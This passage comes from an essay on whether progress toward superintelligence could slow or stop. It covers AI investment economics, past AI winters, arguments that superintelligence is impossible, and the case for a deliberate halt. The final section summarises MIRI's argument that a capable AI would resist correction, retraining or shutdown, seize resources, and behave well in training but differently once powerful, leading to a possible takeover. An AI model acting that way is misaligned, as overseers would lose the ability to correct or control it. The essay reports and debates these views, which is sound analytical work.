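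Revenue is growing quickly too. Businesses worldwide spent $168 billion on cloud computing in the third quarter, and Google's cloud sales rose 103% in a year, according to *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off* (Haranas, 2026). So four companies' capital spending exceeded the whole world's spending on cloud computing, much of which has nothing to do with AI. The comparison overstates the burden, because the equipment lasts for years. Google puts about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment, which last around six years, and the rest into data centres, which last seven to forty. If all four companies had the same mix and the buildings lasted twenty years, $730 billion of investment would add about $92 billion a year to their costs, before electricity, staff and interest. Next year's investment would add further costs.

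Anthropic, a company that depends on AI alone, had revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, fourteen times the figure for a year earlier, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). It reported an $80 billion loss, mostly from a change in the value of notes that convert into shares. Excluding that change and several other items, it made an operating profit of $1.6 billion. In the second quarter it earned about $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing, up from around 70 cents at the end of 2025.

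But Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it earns. Its revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, and it had signed $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $451.6 billion of that is due before the end of 2030, or roughly $108 billion a year. If revenue stopped growing, it would not cover these commitments. Anthropic warned in its own filing that growth may slow sharply, according to Ehsan's *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion* (2026).

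Anthropic has a large cash reserve, and investors were still willing to fund it when it went public in November. It held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering, which raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The shares closed 17% above their offer price on a day when US stock indexes hit seven-month lows, according to Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026).

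It is less clear whether customers profit from AI. In a widely quoted 2025 study, MIT's Project NANDA found that about 95% of organisations had seen no measurable return from generative AI. The sample was small, and the researchers looked for effects on profit soon after each trial. Since then, the number of businesses that bring Anthropic more than $100,000 a year has risen from 950 to 11,900. Companies are still buying AI, though they may be doing so in the hope of future returns.

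In October, the International Monetary Fund named a fall in AI investment as one of the three main threats to financial stability, along with government debt and cyberattacks, according to the Chinese business outlet Caixin's *IMF预警金融稳定三大风险* (2026). The fund fears that the promised profits may not arrive, according to Hale's *Lack of promised profit could tank the global economy* (2026). Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that profits might come too late or the public might lose trust in AI, EconoTimes reported in *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026). The European Central Bank and the US Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee have raised similar concerns, according to Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble* (2026).

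These institutions warn of what could happen but do not predict when. In April, the IMF said a long war in the Middle East could significantly slow AI investment, according to The New Arab's *IMF warns Middle East war driving financial stability risks*. Capital spending by the four large companies still rose 22% between the second and third quarters.

A crash would make borrowing harder, halt many planned data centres and bankrupt developers that depend on investors' money. But owners would keep running the chips already installed wherever customers paid more than the cost of the electricity, and creditors would sell bankrupt companies' machines cheaply. Anthropic would have to pay for much of its reserved capacity even if it didn't use it. Published methods would remain available, and governments that wanted advanced AI for military reasons could keep funding its development.

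If computing budgets fell by 90% and then stayed flat, better hardware and algorithms would make up for the loss in about 18 months at their present rates of improvement. If algorithms improved by a factor of only 1.5 a year, it would take almost three years.

### What the AI winters cut

AI has been through two long slumps in funding, known as AI winters. The first began after researchers promised too much. In 1966, a US government committee concluded that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and American agencies largely stopped funding it. In 1973, the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that AI had not delivered what its supporters had promised, and Britain cut support at most of its universities. The US defence research agency, DARPA, also moved its money towards projects with clear military uses.

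Some research continued while funding was scarce. Researchers in France created the programming language Prolog in 1972, and a team at Stanford built MYCIN, a program that suggested treatments for blood infections. Programs like MYCIN, called expert systems, led businesses and governments to resume funding in the early 1980s. The shortage had lasted somewhat less than ten years.

The second winter began in 1987, when the market for specialised AI computers collapsed because ordinary machines could do the same work for less. Companies found expert systems expensive to maintain, DARPA cut its spending again, and Japan ended its Fifth Generation computer project in 1992 without reaching its main goals. Many researchers carried on under other names, such as machine learning. During the 1990s, banks began to use neural networks to read cheques, and IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion.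 Judged by useful products, the field recovered within about a decade. Neural networks became its dominant method only after AlexNet's success in 2012, about 25 years after the slump began.

Two cases are a small sample, and today's industry differs in ways that could make a crash either more or less damaging to research. Buyers of personal computers and video games paid for faster chips throughout the second winter, and AlexNet ran on two graphics cards made for gamers. AI companies now provide much of the demand for the most advanced chips, so a crash could slow progress in hardware as well as research. But AI now has tens of billions of dollars in revenue, so a company that gave up training new models could still sell the ones it had and later spend the profits on research.

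### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

If AI took over AI research, it might improve fast enough to overcome any shortage of inputs or money. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts this in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and that hardware will reach physical limits. He also argues that ability often grows much more slowly than the resources put into it. For example, exponential growth in computing power has brought only roughly linear gains in the playing strength of chess programs. He thinks the claim that growth will keep accelerating is extraordinary and needs much stronger evidence than its supporters have offered.

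A simple model shows where the two sides disagree. Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and suppose that AI does all the research. Doubling A then doubles the number of artificial researchers that a fixed stock of chips can run. Suppose also that research gets harder in proportion to A^β, where a larger β means that good ideas run out faster. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A/A^β, which gives

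dA/dt = kA^(2−β).

If β is less than 1, the growth rate of efficiency keeps rising, as believers in an explosion expect. If β is 1, efficiency grows exponentially. If β is greater than 1, the growth rate falls, and at β = 2 efficiency grows linearly. Thorstad's bottlenecks make an explosion even harder, because doubling the number of researchers does not double their output if they have to wait for the same computers.

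Genewein and colleagues reply that developers could add the extra researchers very quickly. Chip-makers took decades to increase their research workforce 18-fold. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a developer could run 18 times as many artificial researchers at the same cost after little more than a year. This addresses the concern about the number of researchers but does little to shorten the wait to run experiments.

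Evidence from 2026 suggests that AI research was speeding up despite bottlenecks. The eightfold rise in code at Anthropic came with only a rough doubling, by METR's estimate, in the pace at which its models improved. A gap that large is what one would expect if experiments and human judgement were slowing research. But the pace would have fallen if good ideas had been running out faster than AI could help find them.

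Thorstad's argument is also limited to the claim that there will be no explosion. Even if he is right, AI could still reach superintelligence after several decades of ordinary research, because efficiency in the simple model keeps rising whatever the value of β.

### If AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focus more on how slowly people adopt inventions. They compare AI to electricity and expect it to transform the economy over decades. Factory owners gained little from just replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had redesigned factories around many small motors and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor expect similar delays with AI, especially in fields such as medicine, where mistakes are dangerous and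 regulators are careful.

They do not predict that research will end. But if they are right about adoption, the technology could be hugely valuable after forty years and still ruin the investors who funded its first ten, because most of the investment is going into servers that last about six years.

Anthropic's revenue is the strongest evidence against such a slow timetable. It grew fourteenfold in a year from a base of over a billion dollars, which few products have ever done. Companies can adopt AI much faster than they adopted electric motors because they can use it on computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that buying access to a model is easy but reorganising a hospital or a bank around it will still take decades, and one company's sales don't settle whether that is true.

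AI developers can use a new model in their own research on the day they finish it, without a regulator's approval, and OpenAI and Anthropic already rely heavily on their own agents. AI research could therefore speed up while the rest of the economy changes slowly, as long as somebody funds the research.

### When a slowdown becomes a stop

If ASI were six tenfold steps away, a number chosen only for illustration, developers would reach it in just under six years on the present trend. They would need about nine years if spending stopped growing, and about seventeen if algorithms also improved by only 1.5 times a year. The eleven-year delay would matter a great deal to safety researchers and legislators, but developers would still reach ASI.

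Investors would have to cut spending by 78% every year to stop effective compute from growing through spending cuts alone, because better hardware and algorithms together multiply the effective compute each dollar buys by 4.5 a year. More plausibly, growth from money, hardware and algorithms would stop together. Customers would have to be so satisfied with existing models that nobody paid for better ones, chip-makers cut their research and skilled people found other work.

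Technologies do sometimes lapse for economic reasons. Airlines stopped flying Concorde, the supersonic passenger jet, in 2003 because of falling demand and rising maintenance costs, and no airline has offered supersonic flights since. But AI has thousands of uses, whereas Concorde had only one. AI developers can also sell each improvement along the way, while a slightly faster ordinary jet would not have brought in much extra money for further development.

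People living through a slowdown could easily mistake it for a stop. A British researcher who lost a grant in 1974 could not have known that funding would return within ten years. If progress flattened in the 2030s, governments might reasonably relax, but hardware and algorithms could keep improving until somebody thought another attempt was worth funding.

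## What would count as a reason that superintelligence is impossible

A shortage of money or chips delays research, but somebody can try again when supplies recover. If ASI were impossible, every attempt would fail no matter how much developers spent. Several philosophers, physicists and cognitive scientists have argued that there are limits that would make ASI impossible, and their arguments are easiest to judge against a careful statement of the opposite view.

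### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, calls a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, his name for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument has three premises:

1. People will build AI.
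2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow.

Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing gets in the way. Chalmers allows centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others.

Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise. One is that the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely, and the simulation would behave roughly as a brain does. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without any foresight, so engineers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. A critic could reply that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers also admits that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI before 2040, though he thought it more likely than not by 2100.

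Whether the second premise holds depends on how people build AI. Human reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Similarly, making a brain simulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent than the original brain. With machine learning, developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's AI comes from machine learning, so the premise looks more plausible now than it did in 2010.

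The third premise depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a more intelligent designer can build a proportionately more intelligent machine. If every generation were 10% more intelligent than its maker, the 49th would be over a hundred times as intelligent as the people who started. But if the gain halved each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, no generation would be more than about 21% above the starting point. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to his argument, and Thorstad's doubts about an intelligence explosion also concern diminishing returns. But they would not rule out ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, because a developer could still run a million copies of a machine that was 21% more intelligent than a person.

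### What defeaters leave possible

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Some defeaters are circumstances, such as a nuclear war or a lack of energy. Others are motives, since people might not want to build AI+ or might prevent others from building it. ASI remains possible in all these cases, even if a treaty banned it and prevented anyone from building it for a thousand years.

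Chalmers distinguishes defeaters from structural obstacles, which concern the ability to create ASI. ASI would be impossible for anyone if no mind could be much more intelligent than a human. It would be possible in principle but still out of reach if such minds could exist but humans weren't intelligent enough to begin the process that leads to them. Chalmers doubts that either obstacle exists, and he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to arrive near the upper limit of intelligence. The distinction is less clear for resources, since a lack of energy could be temporary or a permanent fact about the universe.

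Chalmers thought motives were the most likely thing to prevent superintelligence. If he is right and ASI never arrives, it will most probably be because someone decided against it.

### Four kinds of impossibility

Claims that ASI is impossible differ in what they would have to establish:

- A logical claim is that ASI would contradict a theorem of logic.
- A physical claim is that the laws of nature do not allow it, for example because it would need too much energy.
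- A computational claim is that no computer could do the work, or no developer could find the right program, in a realistic amount of time.
- A conceptual claim is that "superintelligence" does not describe anything definite, or that no machine could qualify as intelligent whatever it did.

Many well-known impossibility theorems about AI concern the limits of people's control over advanced AI, not whether superintelligence can be built. The survey *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) lists results on whether people can contain an AI, predict what a superhuman AI will do, or understand its explanations. These results are reasons to worry about ASI.

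Conceptual claims are the quickest to answer. Some psychologists deny that intelligence is a single thing, and if they are right, it may make no sense to call a machine "more intelligent" than a person. Chalmers replies that his argument doesn't need the word, only an ability that helps to build systems with more of the same ability, such as programming, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. He leaves open how strong this link is, and rapid gains in programming might bring few gains in diplomacy.

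John Searle and Ned Block argued that a machine could behave exactly like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence entirely by behaviour. That seems right for the question of whether research will stop, because a company would pay for a machine that designed better medicines than any human chemist, whether or not the machine understood them.

### Gödel's theorem

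In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of formal rules strong enough for ordinary arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. For each such system he constructed a sentence, G, which is true exactly when the system does not prove it. If the system proved G, G would be false. So a system that proves only truths does not prove G, and G is therefore true.

The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that G is true, although a machine that follows the rules cannot prove it. He concluded that no machine is equal to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose later developed a similar argument and suggested that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce.

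The weak step is the claim that a person can see that G is true, which requires knowing that the rules are consistent. That is easy to accept for basic arithmetic, but a person would have no hope of knowing it for a set of rules long enough to describe everything a mathematician can do. A machine can also prove that *if* its rules are consistent, then G is true, and that is usually as much as the person knows. Mathematicians also make mistakes and hold contradictory beliefs, so it is unclear whether a theorem about consistent systems gives them any advantage.

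Chalmers replies that even if Lucas and Penrose are right about computers, his argument does not require AI to be an ordinary computer. Penrose believes that the brain is a physical mechanism, so engineers might one day build a machine that uses the same quantum processes. Their objection would survive this reply only if something nonphysical helped to drive human thought and nobody could reproduce it. Chalmers sees little evidence for that, though he does not regard the matter as settled.

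Gödel's theorem also concerns a narrow kind of task, so a machine that could never prove its own Gödel sentence might still outperform every human chemist, lawyer and general.

### Complex systems

In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith use the mathematics of complex systems to argue that no computer will have human-level intelligence. The brain constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts change how they interact, and its past behaviour is an unreliable guide to what it will do next. Landgrebe and Smith hold that nobody can write equations that adequately describe such a system, and that a computer can run only what somebody can express mathematically.

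It is true that nobody will ever compute what a particular person will be thinking next Tuesday, but a machine can be intelligent without predicting a particular brain. The atmosphere is also a complex system. A computer model cannot forecast the weather on a given day next year, but it can produce storms and seasons that behave much like real ones. Likewise, an artificial mind would need to think well, but it would not need to think what some actual person would have thought.

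Developers also write a learning procedure rather than equations for intelligence, and let it find a network that performs well, often without understanding the result. Landgrebe and Smith answer that learning works only when the training examples are typical of what comes later, and that human life keeps producing situations unlike earlier ones. This is a real difficulty for machines, but people face it too and manage it imperfectly.

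The book came out in August 2022 and includes a chapter on why machines will not master human language. ChatGPT appeared three months later. Landgrebe and Smith could still argue that fluent conversation is not mastery, but the gap between how machines and humans use language is now much smaller.

### A proof that imitating people is intractable

The most technical argument comes from cognitive science. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that human thought is a kind of computation and that a machine could reproduce it in principle, but they argue that finding the right program would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

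They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. Her task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

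Here s is a situation described in n bits, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the behaviours that a human might show in that situation. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get more complicated, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Dr Ingenia needs only a non-negligible chance of success.

The proof works by contradiction and uses a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The puzzle supplies examples of questions with yes-or-no answers, along with a promise: either some short, fast program answers every question correctly, or no short program does noticeably better than guessing. The solver has to find out which. In 2022, the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is intractable, meaning that the time needed grows out of control as the puzzle gets larger. Now suppose that Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then solve the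 puzzle quickly:

1. Give the puzzle's examples to her method, treating the questions as situations and the answers as behaviour.
2. Test the program it produces on new examples.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists. If it does not, there is none.

Because no fast solution exists, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Dr Ingenia's fast method cannot exist either. They call any AI built in the next few decades a "decoy" that may look human in casual use but will fail under careful testing.

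*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) finds the mistake in step 1. Dr Ingenia's method has to work on human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure that a learning method can use. Chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The puzzle's examples, however, can come from almost any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, including ones unlike anything a person does. A method could therefore be excellent at learning about people and useless on such puzzles.

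Guerzhoy also shows that the proof would rule out things machines can already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the labels people give to photographs", the same reasoning implies that no machine can learn to classify the images in ImageNet, which AlexNet did well in 2012. It would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones. He does not claim to have proved the opposite, and he agrees that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

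Language models raise another difficulty, because Dr Ingenia's standard is extremely low and they already guess the next word of a human text far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that their theorem concerns what happens as situations grow without limit, so success at any fixed size does not refute it. But then the theorem does not rule out a machine that handles situations as complicated as those people face.

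Even a repaired proof would be about imitating people, whereas developers of ASI want machines that solve problems. They can often reward a correct answer without knowing how a human would have reached it. The best chess programs, for example, do not play like people, and are stronger as a result. Van Rooij and colleagues were mainly concerned that psychologists would mistake such machines for models of the mind. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* repeats this concern, which could be entirely justified even if ASI existed.

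### The brain's 20 watts

Physics does set limits on thinking machines. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, this comes to

1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, which at Landauer's limit is enough to erase almost 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. It seems to erase far fewer. If the brain has 10¹⁵ connections between neurons, which is a high estimate, and each passes on one signal a second, then each signal uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules. That is nearly seven million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit. Even if every signal involved erasing a thousand bits, the brain would use several thousand times the minimum energy. So Landauer's limit leaves plenty of room for computers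 that are more energy-efficient than the human brain. Computers that never erased anything could in theory avoid the limit altogether.

Machines can also use more power than a brain. Suppose that a machine always needed a thousand times as much power as a brain to do the same thinking, or 20 kilowatts. A one-gigawatt data centre could then run 50,000 such machines, about the size of the group of experts that an ASI must beat under Genewein and colleagues' definition. Energy would rule out ASI only if machines remained far less efficient than that forever.

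Distance limits a brain more than it limits a computer. The fastest nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres a second, so they take about 1.5 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in a glass fibre covers about 300 kilometres.

### Why perfect intelligence is out of reach

Computer scientists have a mathematical definition of ideal intelligence, and they know that no computer can achieve it. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are among the co-authors of the Google DeepMind report, score an agent π by how well it does across all computable environments μ:

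Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(μ, π).

V is the reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. AIXI, an imaginary agent that Hutter devised, gets the highest possible score. No computer can run AIXI, because that would require knowing exactly which programs eventually halt, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

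This is a theorem, but it applies to people too. No human or computer plays perfect chess, since there are far too many possible games to search, but computers still beat every human player. Hutter also described a computable version of AIXI that does at least as well as any program of limited length and running time whose performance it can verify. This version is far too slow to be useful, but it shows that a program can be imperfect and still be much better than people.

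Genewein and colleagues place both AGI and ASI well short of ideal intelligence, which is the far end of their scale. They add that ASI would not be all-powerful and might, for example, never cure ageing. Some goals may be impossible for any intelligence, and an ASI only has to be much better than people at the rest.

### Four tests for a good reason

These arguments go wrong in a few recurring ways, and each suggests a test that a better one would have to pass.

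1. It must not also rule out human brains. People exist, so an argument that no physical system could think as they do must be wrong. Most cognitive scientists assume that human thought gets by on limited time and energy, an idea that *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* calls the Tractable Cognition thesis. An obstacle to machines therefore has to come from some difference between machines and brains.
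2. It must cover every route. A flaw in language models would not stop someone from simulating a brain, evolving artificial minds or inventing a new kind of algorithm.
3. It must set the ceiling near human level. A limit a million times above people would not prevent ASI. The ceiling must also apply to large groups of machines, or a developer could get past it by running more copies.
4. It must fit what machines already do. An argument that implies that computers cannot play chess or learn to recognise photographs has already failed.

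The fourth test gets stricter each year, and it became much stricter in late 2026.

### What machines could do by the end of 2026

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved it. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge chose the direction of the search, which began with an easier version of the problem and then moved to one that might let him combine two ideas. He says Claude came up with a decisive step near the end.

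The proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) says this is probably more Lean than humans have ever written. There is no readable version. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one passed 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

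Mathematicians can trust the proof without reading it. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Andrew Sutherland (2026) found that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. A day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result. Volunteers had used two independent tools to confirm that the code proves the hypothesis itself, not a similar statement, and several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

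Other results came close together. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) describes the solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that OpenAI had announced in September, which was also written in Lean. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger one on the same day as the Riemann proof. Three days later, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, which Scott Aaronson discusses in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). VP ≠ VNP means that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a square table of numbers grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table. The permanent is a sum of products, like the better-known determinant but with no minus signs, and a computer can find a determinant with a modest number of these operations.

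VP ≠ VNP is a conjectured impossibility result, and a useful model for anyone who hopes to prove that ASI is impossible. It defines the task exactly, specifies which operations are allowed, and covers every way of combining them. No argument against ASI comes close to that standard. If the conjecture is true, it limits humans as much as machines, so it gives people no advantage.

Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) reports that some people wonder whether the Riemann proof is the beginning of superintelligence. The proof alone is weak evidence of that, because a skilled mathematician steered the work and mathematics suits machines unusually well, since software can check each attempt. But the proof does discredit the claims that machines only rearrange what people already know and that original mathematics requires something computers lack. It weakens Penrose's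 argument most, because mathematical insight was his main example of something beyond computation, though he could still reply that Alpöge supplied the insight. It weakens Landgrebe and Smith's argument less, because they would expect computers to do well at formal mathematics.

The best evidence on the other side is that models still make mistakes on easy questions. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of each question, their average fell to 86%. Problems with visual perception caused 73% of the errors, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text.

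Small error rates matter in long tasks. A system that gets each step right 97% of the time, and cannot notice its mistakes, will finish 20 steps without an error only about 54% of the time. An ASI must also excel at virtually every task, so a machine that could prove the Riemann hypothesis but misread a simple picture would not qualify. Still, these failures are poor evidence of a permanent barrier. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so models fail more often on it than in ordinary use. Most of the errors concern vision, which even small animals manage with very little energy.

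### A finding that would pass

None of the five main arguments passes all four tests.

| Argument | Leaves room for human brains? | Covers every route? | Puts the ceiling near human level? | Fits what machines do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel's theorem | Only if people escape its limits | No | No | Doubtful |
| Complex systems | Yes | No | Only for language and social life | Doubtful |
| Intractable learning | Unclear | No, only imitation of people | No, far below it | No |
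| Landauer's limit | Yes | All but reversible computers | No, far above it | Yes |
| AIXI is uncomputable | Yes | Yes | No, far above it | Yes |

The limits in the last two rows are real, but far too high to rule out superintelligence. The others would be low enough in at least some tasks, but the arguments for them rest on doubtful steps or leave other routes to superintelligence open.

A better candidate would be a limit in the world rather than in the machine's design. No intelligence can predict a fair coin toss more than half the time. Suppose politics, business and war were mostly random in the same way, and the best human experts already predicted them about as well as anything could. A machine might then be far better than people at mathematics and programming but hardly better at running a country, because there would be almost no room for improvement. This argument would pass all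 four tests, since it allows for human brains, holds for any kind of machine or group of machines, puts the ceiling close to human ability in most fields, and is compatible with the proofs of 2026.

Researchers could test whether there is a ceiling at the accuracy of the best human teams by giving very different systems far more computing power and better information, and seeing whether they all levelled off there. A convincing result would need to hold in many fields and come with an explanation of why nothing could do better. Weather forecasting gives a reason to doubt that such a ceiling exists. Forecasts have gained roughly one day of useful range per decade since about 1980, so the experts of that time were well short of the limit, even though the atmosphere is a standard example of a chaotic system.

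Even if such a finding ruled out ASI as Genewein and colleagues define it, a machine that was superhuman only in science, programming and hacking could still be enormously valuable and dangerous.

### If ASI is impossible and nobody knows it

Developers act on what they believe, so an undiscovered impossibility would not stop them. Let q be a company's estimate of the chance that ASI is possible, h the chance that a year's work succeeds if it is, B the gain from success, and c the yearly cost after sales of ordinary models. A company that looks one year ahead keeps going if

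qhB > c.

Suppose success is worth $100 billion, research loses $1 billion a year, and each year has a 10% chance of success if ASI is possible. The company should then continue as long as it thinks the chance that ASI is possible is above 10%. If it starts at 50% and fails every year, its estimate after t years should be 0.9ᵗ/(1 + 0.9ᵗ), which is 26% after ten years and falls below 10% after 21. If ordinary models earn enough to pay for the research, the company loses nothing by continuing, and no amount of failure is a reason to stop.

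If machine intelligence had a limit above the level of today's models, real developers would probably learn of it even more slowly, because each new model would be better than the last until they came close to the limit. After that, a company could reasonably blame poor data or the wrong algorithm, as researchers did in the AI winters, sometimes correctly.

A shared belief that something is impossible can discourage research even without a proof. In 1775, the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle. Mathematicians did not prove that squaring the circle was impossible until 1882. But the academy was only refusing to read other people's proposals, and amateurs kept working on both problems. For such a belief to end research on ASI, investors and governments in several countries would have to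 adopt it at about the same time, and any that didn't could carry on alone.

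## The case for a deliberate halt

If shortages only delay research, and nobody has shown that ASI is impossible, the research will probably end only if people decide to stop it. Advocates of a halt argue that nobody knows how to make ASI safe, that nobody could undo a failure, and that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's means of checking them. Some think extinction is almost certain if the work continues, while others think a much smaller risk is reason enough to stop.

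### Why Yudkowsky and Soares expect extinction

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares is its president. They mean the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, literally, at least for any ASI built with methods like today's.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin their argument with how developers make AI. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), training starts with billions of random numbers, called weights. After each attempt at a task, a program adjusts every weight slightly, depending on whether that weight made the right answer more or less likely. After billions of repetitions the model gives intelligent answers, but nobody can predict from the weights how it will behave in a new situation. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this process to growing a plant.

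Training also rewards what a model does, and the drives behind that behaviour may differ from what the developer wanted. Evolution favoured people who ate energy-rich food, giving them a taste for sweetness. Once people had modern chemistry, they invented sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win human approval might please people during training but do something very different once it had more power.

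MIRI's *The Problem* adds that almost any goal gives a capable AI a reason to resist correction, because the AI is less likely to reach that goal if people switch it off or retrain it. More resources help with nearly any goal, so it also has a reason to acquire them. Such an AI could harm people without malice, just as people destroy the forests where orangutans live because they want the land, though most have nothing against orangutans.

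Engineers usually learn from their failures, but an ASI with the wrong goals could prevent anyone from trying again. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction at "upward of 90%" unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

The first step is hard to dispute, but the comparison with evolution is weaker because developers, unlike evolution, can inspect a model, choose what it learns from and notice when something has gone wrong, though imperfectly. A critical review in Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would actually defeat humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman AI. If extinction requires a bad answer to all three, and each bad answer has a 50% chance given the ones before it, the total risk is 12.5%. For the total to reach 90%, each would have to be about 97% likely.

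Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Anyone can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even without knowing which moves it will play. But the comparison assumes that the AI and humanity are already opponents, which is much of what critics dispute.

Some researchers have become less worried. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance of extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment.

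### Why a 10% risk would be enough

A lower risk of extinction than Yudkowsky and Soares estimate would still justify a halt. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's technical governance team considers even a 10% chance unacceptable. Societies routinely take strict precautions against accidents, such as those in the nuclear industry, that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. With eight billion people alive, a 10% risk means 800 million expected deaths, and even a 1% risk means 80 million.

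A supporter of a halt can still want ASI eventually. In the earlier invented example, a 10% risk of disaster made building ASI worth −$1,100 billion to the world. If researchers used a halt to reduce the risk to 2%, building ASI afterwards would be worth +$580 billion, minus the cost of the delay. If the risk stayed at 10%, building ASI after the halt would still have a negative expected value.

The team wants to stop research before AGI can automate it, because going from AGI to ASI might take only months. It expects some support from people who do not fear an AI takeover, since a halt would also reduce the dangers of mass unemployment, misuse and war.

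### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists widely agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, has counted 71,390 signatures.

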